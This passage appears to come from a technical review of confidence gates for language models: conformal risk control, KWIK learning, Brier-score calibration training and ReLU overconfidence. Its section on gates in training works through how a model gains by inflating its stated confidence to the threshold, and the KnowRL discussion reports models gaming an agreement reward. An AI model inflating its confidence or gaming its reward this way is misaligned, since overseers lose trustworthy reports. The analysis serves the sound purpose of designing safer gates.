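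The sum lets the system answer more often, but its guarantee is weaker than that of the confidence bound. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes guarantees about expected error from those that hold with high probability. If the guarantee covers only expected error, a developer with an unlucky calibration set may get a threshold whose error rate is well over target. The high-probability guarantee is better for a gate that she will set once and rely on for months. Neither guarantee accounts for the size of an error, and some broken patches do far more harm than others. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extends the conformal approach to losses of varying size, such as the squared error of a health forecast.

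### Why outcome labels break the circle

None of these procedures depends on where the score comes from. Geifman and El-Yaniv assume nothing about the score, and Dong and Shinnou need it only to rank cases. It may come from the same parameters as the answer and reflect the same gaps in knowledge. Even if the score were a random number, every threshold would accept a random sample of cases, with the same error rate as the whole set. If the system were wrong 10% of the time and the target were 1%, a threshold could pass only by chance, and the confidence level already limits the probability of that.

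The procedure avoids the fault in Roxanne's log because a calibration set can show that the score is useless. The model only sorts the cases, and the labels are the reason to trust the result.

The circularity would return if the model also supplied the labels. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, the model itself judges how similar its sampled answers are. That is harmless in a score, but using a model's judgments of whether its own answers are true as labels would repeat Roxanne's mistake. Even independent labels can be poor. For open-ended questions, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if a program rated it similar enough to a reference answer, so their guarantee concerns similarity rather than truth. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) raises the same issue for models that translate questions into database queries, where the reported risk depends on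 labels obtained by running the queries.

The guarantee holds only if future cases resemble the calibration cases. Formally, the two must be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The guarantee lapses if the inputs change, for example because users begin to write in another language, or if the developer replaces the model or changes how it generates answers. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers only the average error rate across accepted cases. An agent with a certified error rate of 1% could be wrong on 10% of its database patches if those make up a tenth of what it merges. To rule this out, the developer would have to certify database patches separately, using another few hundred labels.

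A poor score makes the gate abstain more often rather than exceed its error target. With a 10% target, Qwen2.5-14B answered 86.5% of the common-sense questions and Vicuna-13B only 13.2%, partly because Vicuna makes more mistakes. Geifman and El-Yaniv isolated the effect of the score by testing two scores on the same network, using photographs from a larger collection. The first was the network's highest output value, and the second was how much its output varied over repeated runs with some of its units randomly switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second. To meet a strict target, the network would have had to abstain much more often with the second score.

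### Learners that may never be wrong

A certified threshold still permits some errors. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) asked what it would take for a learner to say "I don't know" whenever it might be wrong. In their KWIK framework, the learner starts with a class of candidate rules. The environment secretly picks one as the true rule and presents inputs one at a time, in whatever order is worst for the learner. For each input, the learner either predicts the output or replies "I don't know", and it sees the correct output only after an "I don't know". A run fails if even one prediction is off by more than a set tolerance, and the chance of a failed run must stay below a set limit. The number of "I don't know" replies must also stay below a bound, since a learner could otherwise avoid all mistakes by never predicting.

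If the class is finite and the observations are free of noise, a simple elimination algorithm meets these requirements. The learner keeps a list of all the rules that fit the observations so far. If they all predict the same output for a new input, it returns that output. If their predictions differ, it returns "I don't know", receives the correct output, and removes every rule that predicted something else.

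Li and colleagues illustrate this with the example of a bar. One patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict fights without knowing who these two are. With three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cal, there are six possible rules, one for each way of assigning the two roles. On the first night, Ann and Bob come. The two rules in which Cal is the peacemaker predict a fight, and the other four predict peace. The learner answers "I don't know", a fight breaks out, and it eliminates the four rules that predicted peace. If all three patrons come the next night, both remaining rules predict peace, so the learner does too. If Ann comes alone, the two rules disagree, and the learner has to answer "I don't know" again.

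Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one rule, so a class of |H| rules allows at most |H| − 1 such replies, which is five here. With 20 patrons there are 380 rules, so the learner can give at most 379 such replies. A learner that memorised the outcome for each group of patrons might give more than a million. This limit holds even if tomorrow's patrons don't resemble yesterday's, whereas a certified threshold requires that they do.

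Even so, a learner that is allowed no mistakes may rarely give an answer. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum consider classes of rules in which exactly one input has the answer "yes", like a lock that opens to one code in a million. A learner that may never be wrong has to reply "I don't know" to almost every code until it meets the right one. If it is allowed one mistake, it can answer "no" every time and be wrong only on the right code. For any finite class of |H| rules, Sayedi and colleagues show that allowing one mistake reduces the bound on "I don't know" replies from |H| − 1 to about √(2|H|). For a million rules, the bound falls from 999,999 to about 1,414.

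El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the same principle for a learner that trains once on a fixed sample and then acts only where all the rules that fit the sample agree. Such a learner never errs, and they prove that no other error-free learner can act more often. They also remark that this gate differs from a threshold on a confidence score. The gate depends on all the rules that fit the sample, while a model's score usually comes from only the one it learned. But if the class of possible rules is infinite, even one as simple as all the straight lines that could divide two groups of points, there are distributions of inputs on which the learner would never act.

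All of this assumes the true rule is in the class. Suppose a feud between Ann and Bob causes the fights in the bar, and Cal makes no difference. After the fight on the first night, the learner keeps the two rules in which Cal is the peacemaker. When all three patrons come, both rules predict peace, so the learner predicts peace, but a fight breaks out. Because the learner didn't reply "I don't know", it never sees the outcome, so it will make the same mistake every time all three come.

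Li and colleagues note that the learner may cross out every rule and so discover that the correct one was not among them. But this can't happen when there are only two possible outcomes. The learner crosses out rules only after they have disagreed, and if they disagreed between fight and peace, some of them must have been right. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, drop the assumption that one of the rules is correct and let the best one be somewhat inaccurate. They find that learning can then be substantially slower, even for simple problems. Developers can't rely on the assumption for software patches, since nobody can list the possible rules for whether a patch works. They have to check some of the agent's confident answers as well as its doubtful ones, and a calibration set includes both.

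### A gate outside the model, or abstention trained into it

Developers can also train a model to abstain without a separate gate, typically by rewarding right answers, penalising wrong ones and giving "I don't know" a score in between. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

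A fair comparison has to hold coverage fixed. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right will produce fewer false answers than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. But the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the outside gate to answer the same share of questions as the trained model, then compared their error rates.

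Training can lower a model's error rate by improving its choice of which answers to withhold or by improving the answers themselves. Suppose a model is wrong on 40 of 100 questions, and a gate withholds 25 answers, 20 of them wrong. The remaining 75 answers include 20 errors, or 27%. If training also corrects three more of these answers than it spoils, 17 errors remain, or 23%, although the model has become no better at judging when to abstain.

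Zhang and colleagues found that this second effect explains most of the benefit of a leading training method, TruthRL. Of the answers that TruthRL's models withheld, 84.3% would have been wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a gate based on semantic entropy, applied to the original models without TruthRL training. It was 59.5% for a gate based on the plain probability that the model assigned to its answer. If TruthRL had been compared only with this weaker gate, the training would have seemed to add a skill that a better score also provides.

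Their alternative is to train the model only for accuracy and then put a gate outside it. The gate uses a *probe*, a small classifier trained on labelled answers to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. At equal coverage, this approach had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's and 8 to 9 points below those of two other methods. The lead over TruthRL depends entirely on one of the three models, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. On the other two, TruthRL was slightly better on average.

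The evidence about control is stronger. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three rewards for abstaining (+0.5, 0 and −0.5), while a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. By Chow's reasoning, a model with these rewards should answer when its chance of being right is above 75%, 50% and 25% respectively, so its coverage should vary widely. In eight of nine settings, coverage varied by less than 5 points. A developer can still test such a model on labelled cases and compute a bound on its error rate. But if the bound is too high, she has no threshold to raise, and retraining with a different reward may hardly change how often the model answers.

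Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also found more benefit in an outside gate. They used 8,000 labelled examples to train a separate add-on to the model Qwen3-14B to judge its answers. Compared with a gate based on the model's own rescaled confidence, the add-on raised coverage on trivia questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate on those answered from 23.0% to 14.5%. Using the same labels only to rescale the model's confidence didn't change the ranking and brought no improvement. Training the model itself to abstain took more than ten times as much computing time, and the results varied too much from run to run to show a benefit. The study tried one small recipe for this training, and a larger effort might succeed. On a different set of questions, without recalibration, 43% of the answers that the outside gate released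 were wrong, and never answering would have scored better under the study's scoring.

Training also changes the scores that an outside gate relies on. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training for accuracy made all three models answer better, but it often made Llama-3.1-8B's own confidence much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe refitted to the trained model kept much more of this ability. A developer who retrains a model therefore has to set its gate again from new outcome labels, even if the model has become more accurate.

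## What training teaches a model to report about itself

A certified threshold limits a gate's error rate whatever score it uses, but a poor score forces the gate to abstain more often. Developers can build a score from four main signals. All of them come from the model, and each measures something different. (A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token it might write next.)

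| Signal | How to obtain it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read off the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer | How expected this exact wording was |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number | What the model has learned to say about answers of this kind |
| Output consistency | Have the model answer many times, or compare the probabilities of all the options | How strongly its answers concentrate on one |
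| Probe | Feed the model's internal activity to a small classifier trained on labelled answers | Whatever separated right from wrong answers among the labelled ones |

Token probability reflects uncertainty about wording as well as facts. If a model splits its probability evenly between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", neither wording gets more than 50%, even though both name the same city. Semantic entropy, the score that Dong and Shinnou used, avoids this by grouping answers by meaning. Long answers can have the opposite problem, a score that is too high, because researchers often average over the tokens. If a ten-token sentence has nine tokens at 99% and a person's name at 30%, the geometric average is 88%, so a gate set at 85% would let the sentence through.

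When a model has learned something false, several measures of its confidence can be misleadingly high at once. For example, a model that wrongly credits a minor novel to a famous author might give the famous name a high probability, repeat it in ten tries out of ten, and state 95% confidence. A probe might do better, but only if such mistakes leave a trace in the model's internal activity and the labelled answers used to train the probe include enough of them.

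### Rewarding an honest number

Developers train many reasoning models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A right answer typically earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Any confidence the model states has no effect on the reward, so a wrong answer given with 99% confidence earns the same 0 as one given with 10%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in this reward lowers the model's confidence in its wrong answers.

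The usual remedy is to subtract a *Brier penalty*, the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. Let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be the stated confidence. The reward becomes

a − (c − a)²

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero only when the model states its true chance of success. Here is how the reward works out for an answer with a 60% chance of being right:

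| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.998 | −0.903 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

A penalty is a *strictly proper scoring rule* if reporting the true probability is the only way to minimize its expected value. The squaring is essential because, if the penalty were the plain gap between c and a, its expected value at p = 60% would be 0.6 − 0.2c, and the model would minimize it by claiming 100%.

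The accuracy reward is also necessary, because with the Brier penalty alone a model could write nonsense, state 0% confidence and receive a perfect score. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) cites this danger as the reason for keeping the accuracy reward. With both terms, a model that states its true chance of success, p, has an expected reward of p², so raising that chance from 60% to 70% raises the expected reward from 0.36 to 0.49.

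The Brier penalty can't supply information the model lacks, however. Suppose two kinds of patch look the same to the model, but one works 90% of the time and the other 10%. If both kinds are equally common, the best report for either is 50%. The penalty trains the model to use the information it has about its chances, so it doesn't address the circularity problem, which concerns information the model lacks.

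### Calibration rewards in practice

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with this reward on factual questions. Its accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while its calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The share of its errors made with confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

A model that is right 36% of the time could achieve most of that by lowering all its confidence scores. Always stating 36% would give an average Brier penalty of about 0.23, but training reduced the model's penalty from 0.504 to 0.166. Its confidence must therefore have distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

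In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues taught a model to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever it was unsure. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. If p is the chance of being right, using the marker raises the expected score when 3.5p > 5p − 2(1 − p), which means when p is below about 57%. Across six sets of questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. A gate that relied on the marker would still have let through the other 41% of wrong answers.

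The Brier reward does not always improve discrimination. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. The calibration error fell, but AUROC did not rise. They trace the failure to the confidence levels the model stated before training. In three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses came with confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the confidence levels a model tries, and they prove that the training signal for each level is proportional to how often the model states it. A model that almost never states 30% confidence therefore has almost no chance to learn when 30% would be right.

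The trained model learned to report one of a few high confidence values. It answered 39.1% fewer problems correctly on one mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A gate with a fixed confidence threshold would have accepted answers at nearly the same rate on both tests.

Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage before the reinforcement learning. They have the model attempt each question 50 times, and set a target confidence for each attempt halfway between the overall success rate and the outcome of that attempt. If 30 of the 50 attempts succeed, the target is 80% for the successful ones and 30% for the failed ones. They train the model on equal numbers of examples at each target, so that it learns to state low confidence as well as high. Adding this stage improved both calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement-learning methods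 they tested.

Fan and colleagues found that models trained to state their confidence as a number effectively used fewer than ten different values, and that right and wrong answers often shared the same value. Their method instead reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and uses their relative probability as the score. This score can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly, without the model having to sample a different number first. The method had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods they compared, on both mathematics and code.

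The right target also depends on when the model gives its estimate. Before it starts to reason, it can only estimate how often it solves problems like this one, but afterwards it can judge a particular answer. Finlay and colleagues train a model to give both estimates. If it solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, the target beforehand is 60% on every attempt, and the target afterwards is 100% on the six successes and 0% on the four failures. On a mathematics test, this cut a 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error by 52.5% compared with the best method that uses a single estimate. A gate that decides whether to release an answer needs the later estimate, while the earlier one could help an agent decide whether to attempt a task.

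Some of these gains carry over to other kinds of question. Finlay and colleagues' method had the lowest calibration error and Brier penalty of those compared on graduate-level science and trivia, but was only competitive on a set of short factual questions. A method can outperform others on new questions and still be too inaccurate for a gate. Terven and colleagues' add-on, for example, was much less reliable on a different set of questions.

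### What a trained score tracks

Explaining why such gains fade requires knowing what the model learned. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated this in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, using ten small open models and multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, so that each question tested only whether they knew the answer.

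For each question, the researchers computed two numbers from the probabilities that the model assigned to the options. They took the probability of the right option as the model's accuracy on that question. They defined its *output consistency* as

1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88. If the favoured option is right, its accuracy is 0.97, and if the favoured option is wrong, its accuracy is 0.01. The consistency is the same either way.

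Yax and colleagues then trained a copy of each model, with a probe attached, to predict how accurately the original model would answer a question. The test questions covered different topics from the training questions. Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy on the test topics. After training, the correlation for the probe's predictions was 0.73, and the improvement held for every model and every set of questions. Some of the gain may come from switching from stated confidence to the probe, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

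Despite the correlation of 0.73, the errors in the predictions followed a pattern. Yax and colleagues plotted the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, against its accuracy on medical questions. The predictions were high where the model consistently picked the right option, lower where its answers varied, and high again on many questions where it consistently picked a wrong one. They never fell below 25%, the level of chance with four options, although its accuracy on many questions was near zero. To predict less than 25%, the model would have had to predict that it would do worse than guessing, which amounts to identifying its usual answer as wrong.

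The same predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the consistency of the model's outputs, compared with 0.81 for accuracy. The researchers had trained the model to predict whether it would be right, but on these questions it had mostly learned to predict whether it would always give the same answer.

Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with predictions correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). This is probably because the test problems, though from a separate category, closely resembled those used in training. To check this, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all the sets of questions. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions, but tracked consistency on science and medicine questions.

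The pattern also appeared among individual questions. The researchers measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was in meaning from the nearest training questions. Predictions tended to be closer to consistency than to accuracy as this distance grew. The trend is clear but loose, with a correlation of 0.49, so a developer could not tell from distance alone whether a given score reflects consistency or accuracy.

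Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learned two skills. The first is to detect how concentrated their own answers are, which works for any question and appears early in training. The second is to recall how well they do on particular topics, much as a colleague might learn that someone is good at algebra and bad at history. It appears later and doesn't extend far beyond the topics in training. Moving the probe from the end of the network to the middle left the models able to track consistency but largely unable to track accuracy, which supports the distinction.

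If this is right, the outcome labels used in training give a model something like the calibration curve in Roush's account of self-doubt, but only for topics on which its answers were graded. On other topics, the model relies on agreement among its own answers.

The models may have contained information about their repeated mistakes that the training failed to extract. Agolli's distinction between containing information about an error and having access to it allows for this. But the training found no general sign of a confidently held false belief, even though the probe read the models' internal activity directly and the copies could change in any way that improved their predictions. The result may differ for larger models, or for models that reason before they answer.

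### More repeated errors, and a reward for agreement

How much harm this does depends on how often models repeat their mistakes with high confidence. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a *base model*, trained only to predict text, into an assistant that follows instructions. They gave 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and post-trained models, and counted the wrong answers that a model gave with an average token probability of at least 95%. The base models made between 38 and 104 such errors. Their post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times.

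The multiples overstate the damage, since the post-trained models also gave many more right answers at that level. It is more informative to treat 95% as the threshold of a gate and work out coverage and selective risk from the published counts:

| Model | Coverage, base | Selective risk, base | Coverage, post-trained | Selective risk, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11.1% | 3.9% | 24.7% | 24.8% |
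| Qwen3-8B | 8.7% | 2.6% | 31.0% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5% | 2.6% | 25.1% | 10.7% |

A developer who set the threshold on the base model and kept it after post-training would have accepted two to four times as many answers, roughly a tenth to a quarter of them wrong.

Some of the increase came from the chat format in which people usually address an assistant. But when Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same bare prompts as the base models, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors. The researchers attribute much of this to preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another without limiting how large the gap between them can grow. Limiting the gap while training Mistral-7B reduced its confident errors by up to 35%.

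Asking the models again rarely exposed these errors. Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers to each question, and in 68.4% of cases the models kept giving the same wrong name. Semantic entropy, which depends on answers varying, had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models but only 0.51, barely above chance, on the post-trained ones. This drop may be specific to these questions, many of which are about obscure people and places. Zhang and colleagues found that semantic entropy was good at detecting wrong answers from models of similar size, including Qwen3-8B.

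Since output consistency misses repeated errors, training a model to be more consistent could make them harder to detect. Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, trained two models in this way to recognise what they can and cannot do. The method needs no outcome labels and works as follows:

1. The model invents a task that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself.
2. It judges the task eight separate times, answering "feasible" or "infeasible" each time.
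3. The reward is the share of the eight judgements that agree with the majority.
4. Training makes tasks and judgements with high rewards more likely.

If six of the eight judgements are "feasible", the reward is 0.75. If all eight are "feasible", the reward is 1, even if the model can't do the task. As with Roxanne's log, the score is highest when a source always agrees with itself.

The method can still improve a model's judgements, as long as they are right more often than not. Rewarding the majority pushes a model that judges a task correctly seven times in ten towards ten in ten, but it pushes a model that is right only three times in ten towards zero. In the second case, it also removes the disagreement between judgements that a gate might have used to detect the error.

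Kale and Dhami report a gain of 28% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 33.56% to 42.99%. This figure mainly measures agreement again, because it compares the model's judgements with the labels it gave to tasks it had invented. They also tested whether models could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, using an outside test. Llama's F1 score rose from 56.1 to 63.1 and that of Qwen 2.5 7B from 62.2 to 68.3. F1 combines the share of relevant questions a model identifies with the share of its identifications that are correct. These gains are real evidence of improvement because the answers were known independently, although recognising that a question has no answer is different from recognising that one's own answer is wrong.

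The models also raised their reward without learning anything about themselves. They began to generate trivially easy or needlessly complicated tasks, and to use certain keywords on which their judgements nearly always agreed. Kale and Dhami had to filter these out, for instance by removing tasks about making images or video, which a text-only model can easily recognise as infeasible.

### Knowing more and abstaining well

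The experiments so far involve small models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that shows how the leading ones behave when they don't know a fact. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its *hallucination rate* is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. It differs from selective risk, which is the share of wrong answers among all the answers the model gave. A model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and one incorrectly has a hallucination rate of 100% and a selective risk of 1%.

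The benchmark also reports accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and a net score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It therefore gets about 12% of the questions wrong, out of the 21% it doesn't get right. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the accuracy and hallucination rates of two Google models. The remaining figures in this table follow from the published ones, leaving partly right answers aside:

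| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | about 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% | about 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% | about 4% |

Among these three models, the more accurate ones also guess more often when they lack the answer. Carbon's accuracy is 10 percentage points higher than Argon's, but its hallucination rate is nearly three times as high. The tiny LFM3-1.7B has a hallucination rate of 8%, lower than Carbon's 11% at its high reasoning setting, although a model that small can store far fewer facts than the leading models. Knowledge and abstention are distinct enough that Artificial Analysis (2026) gives them separate weights in its overall index, 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination.

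A model can have a low hallucination rate because it declines often, even if it is poor at telling which questions it can answer correctly. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Fable attempts about 91% of the questions and Carbon about 63%. If a gate let Fable answer only the 63% on which it was most confident, its selective risk might fall below Carbon's or stay above it. The benchmark measures each model at only one level of caution, so it doesn't show which model's confidence score would work better in a gate.

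### Why an averaged loss leaves no room for ignorance

A model may report 50% confidence because it has evidence that success and failure are equally likely, or because it has no evidence either way. The Brier penalty is the same in both cases. The difference may not matter for a single decision to act or abstain, since Chow's rule uses only the probability of success. But it does matter to a developer who wants to know whether more data would help, or how far to trust the 50%.

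Some researchers have also tried to train models to report how uncertain their probabilities are, by having them output a distribution Q over the possible probabilities. For a coin, a narrow Q around 50% expresses confidence that the coin is fair, while a wide Q expresses great uncertainty about its bias. Training scores each probability θ drawn from Q against the outcome and penalises Q by the average loss over all the draws.

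Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) showed that this cannot work. For the Brier loss, the argument takes one line. If Q has mean m and variance v, the average loss on an outcome y is

E[(θ − y)²] = (m − y)² + v

The variance only adds to the loss, so whatever the outcomes are, the model does better by keeping the mean and shrinking the variance to zero. The same holds for every convex loss, by Jensen's inequality, which states that the loss at the average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses. The best Q is therefore always a single point, and training rewards the model for reporting no uncertainty about the coin's bias.

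Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias three times and gets two heads and a tail. A careful observer who began with no idea of the bias would give it a wide distribution, with a mean of 0.60 and a variance of 0.04 (this is the Bayesian answer for a flat prior). These are the average losses over the three tosses:

| Report | Loss from the mean | Loss from the variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
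| Wide distribution around 0.60 | 0.227 | 0.040 | 0.267 |
| Certainty that the bias is 0.60 | 0.227 | 0 | 0.227 |
| Certainty that the bias is 2/3 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.222 |

The careful report ranks last. After 3,000 tosses with 2,000 heads, the best report is again certainty that the bias is exactly 2/3. Because the model reports the same certainty after 3 tosses as after 3,000, we can't tell from it how much evidence the model has. Bengs and colleagues point out that concave losses give even stranger results. With such a loss, two heads and a tail would make the model certain that the coin always lands heads, which the tail rules out.

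They trace the difficulty to missing data. A model can learn the probability of heads by comparing its predictions with coin tosses, but the data contain no correct level of uncertainty about that probability for it to learn from. Developers can add a penalty for straying too far from a prior distribution, and with the right penalty the model reports the uncertainty that Bayesian inference would give. That uncertainty then depends partly on the prior the developers chose.

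Several independent labels for the same input restore some of the missing information. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) develop this reply in *Experts Don't Cheat*. Imagine two jars of coins. Every coin in the first jar is fair. Half the coins in the second have two heads and half have two tails, and the model can't see which is which. If it sees one toss of each coin, both jars give half heads, and it should predict 50% for both. If it sees two tosses of each coin, the jars look quite different. The two tosses match half the time in the first jar and always in the second. In numbers, the variance of the bias within a jar is

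P(two heads) − P(heads)²

which is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the first jar and 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the second.

Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict pairs of answers to the same input, giving it the first answer before it predicts the second. If the model already has the true probabilities, the first answer doesn't change its prediction. A large change shows that the model didn't have them. They prove that a model that uses the first answer as well as possible also correctly estimates, on average, how far its own probabilities are from the true ones.

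This doesn't contradict Bengs and colleagues, who consider a loss computed from one outcome at a time. The approach requires collecting at least two independent answers to the same input, and it doesn't help when the outcome involves no chance. If a patch either passes its tests every time or fails them every time, a second run adds no information, and all of the model's doubt about the patch comes from ignorance. The estimate is also correct only on average over inputs like those in training.

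### When passing the gate pays

A Brier penalty makes honesty the best policy only if nothing else depends on the number. A confidence gate breaks that condition, because the same number decides whether the system may act. Suppose a developer trains a model with the gate in place. A report of at least t passes the gate and earns a bonus R, and the Brier penalty has weight w. For an answer with true chance p, below t, the two reports worth considering have these expected values:

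- reporting p: −w × p(1 − p)
- reporting t: R − w × p(1 − p) − w(t − p)²

The model gains by reporting t whenever

R > w(t − p)²

The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so small exaggerations incur little penalty. With t = 80% and w = 1, a bonus of only 0.01 makes it worthwhile to report 80% for any answer with a true chance between 70% and 80%. A bonus of 0.09 extends this range down to 50%. Reporting more than 80% would only add to the penalty, so every inflated report is exactly 80%. If the true chances are spread evenly between 50% and 80%, only about 65% of the answers reported at 80% will be right.

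Training can create such a bonus without anyone intending it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but only if the gate releases it, while the Brier penalty applies to every answer. Then R equals p, because passing the gate adds a point whenever the answer is right. With t = 80% and w = 1, inflating the report to 80% raises the model's expected score for every answer whose chance of being right is between about 28% and 80%, so the model would report 80% for some answers that are wrong more than two times in three.

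A heavier penalty is a costly fix. To limit inflation to 5 percentage points when passing earns 1 point, w would have to be 400, and the penalty would swamp the reward for being right. It is better to make the model bear the loss from bad actions too. If a working patch earns b and a broken one loses L, passing the gate is worth

p × b − (1 − p) × L = (b + L)(p − L / (b + L))

When t is set by Chow's rule, at L / (b + L), this is negative for every p below t, so the model has nothing to gain by inflating its report. The incentive returns if the developer sets a stricter gate than the training rewards imply. If b = L, the break-even point is 50%. Under a 90% gate, acting then has a positive value for every patch with p between 50% and 90%, and the model gains by inflating its report whenever that value exceeds the penalty.

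Developers can also keep the gate out of training, reward the model only for accurate reports, and choose the threshold afterwards from new outcome labels. That works until they retrain the model on records of its use, in which the tasks counted as completed are those that passed the gate. The model would not need a long search to learn to inflate its confidence. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models already stated high confidence for nearly everything before calibration training began, so a bonus for passing the gate would only have to reinforce that behavior.

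## Why confidence can stay high on unfamiliar inputs

A model that isn't rewarded for inflating its confidence can still be confidently wrong about inputs unlike its training data. Yax and colleagues trained models to predict their own accuracy, but the models could do so only on topics close to the training questions. On other topics, they mostly predicted how consistent their answers would be. A certified threshold doesn't solve the problem, because its guarantee no longer holds when the inputs change. A gate would still be safe if confidence always fell on unfamiliar inputs, but in one common type of neural network it can rise.

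### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier computes a score for each possible class and converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes, its confidence in the favoured one depends only on the gap g between their scores:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

In a *ReLU network*, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it isn't. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such a network becomes almost certain of its answer on inputs that are far enough away. The argument runs as follows:

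1. Take any input, which is a list of numbers, and multiply all the numbers by a growing factor. The input moves away from the origin in a straight line.
2. Along the way, some units switch between passing on zero and passing on their sum. Beyond some distance, none of them switches again.
3. From there on, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed constants, so each class's score changes at a constant rate with distance.
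4. Unless the leading scores change at exactly the same rate, the gap between them keeps growing, and confidence tends to 100%.

Suppose the gap is 0.5 times the distance from the origin:

| Distance | Gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 99.995% |

If all the training data lie within a distance of 4, the network is at most 88% confident on inputs in that range. A gate with a threshold of 99% would abstain on all of those inputs but act on every input beyond a distance of about 9, where there was no training data. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because halving them all only moves the distance at which confidence reaches 99.3% from 10 to 20.

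Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, in which a training example affects the scores only of inputs close to it. All the scores approach zero far from the training data, so the network gives every class nearly the same probability. High confidence far from the data therefore results from how ReLU networks extrapolate, and other designs can avoid it.

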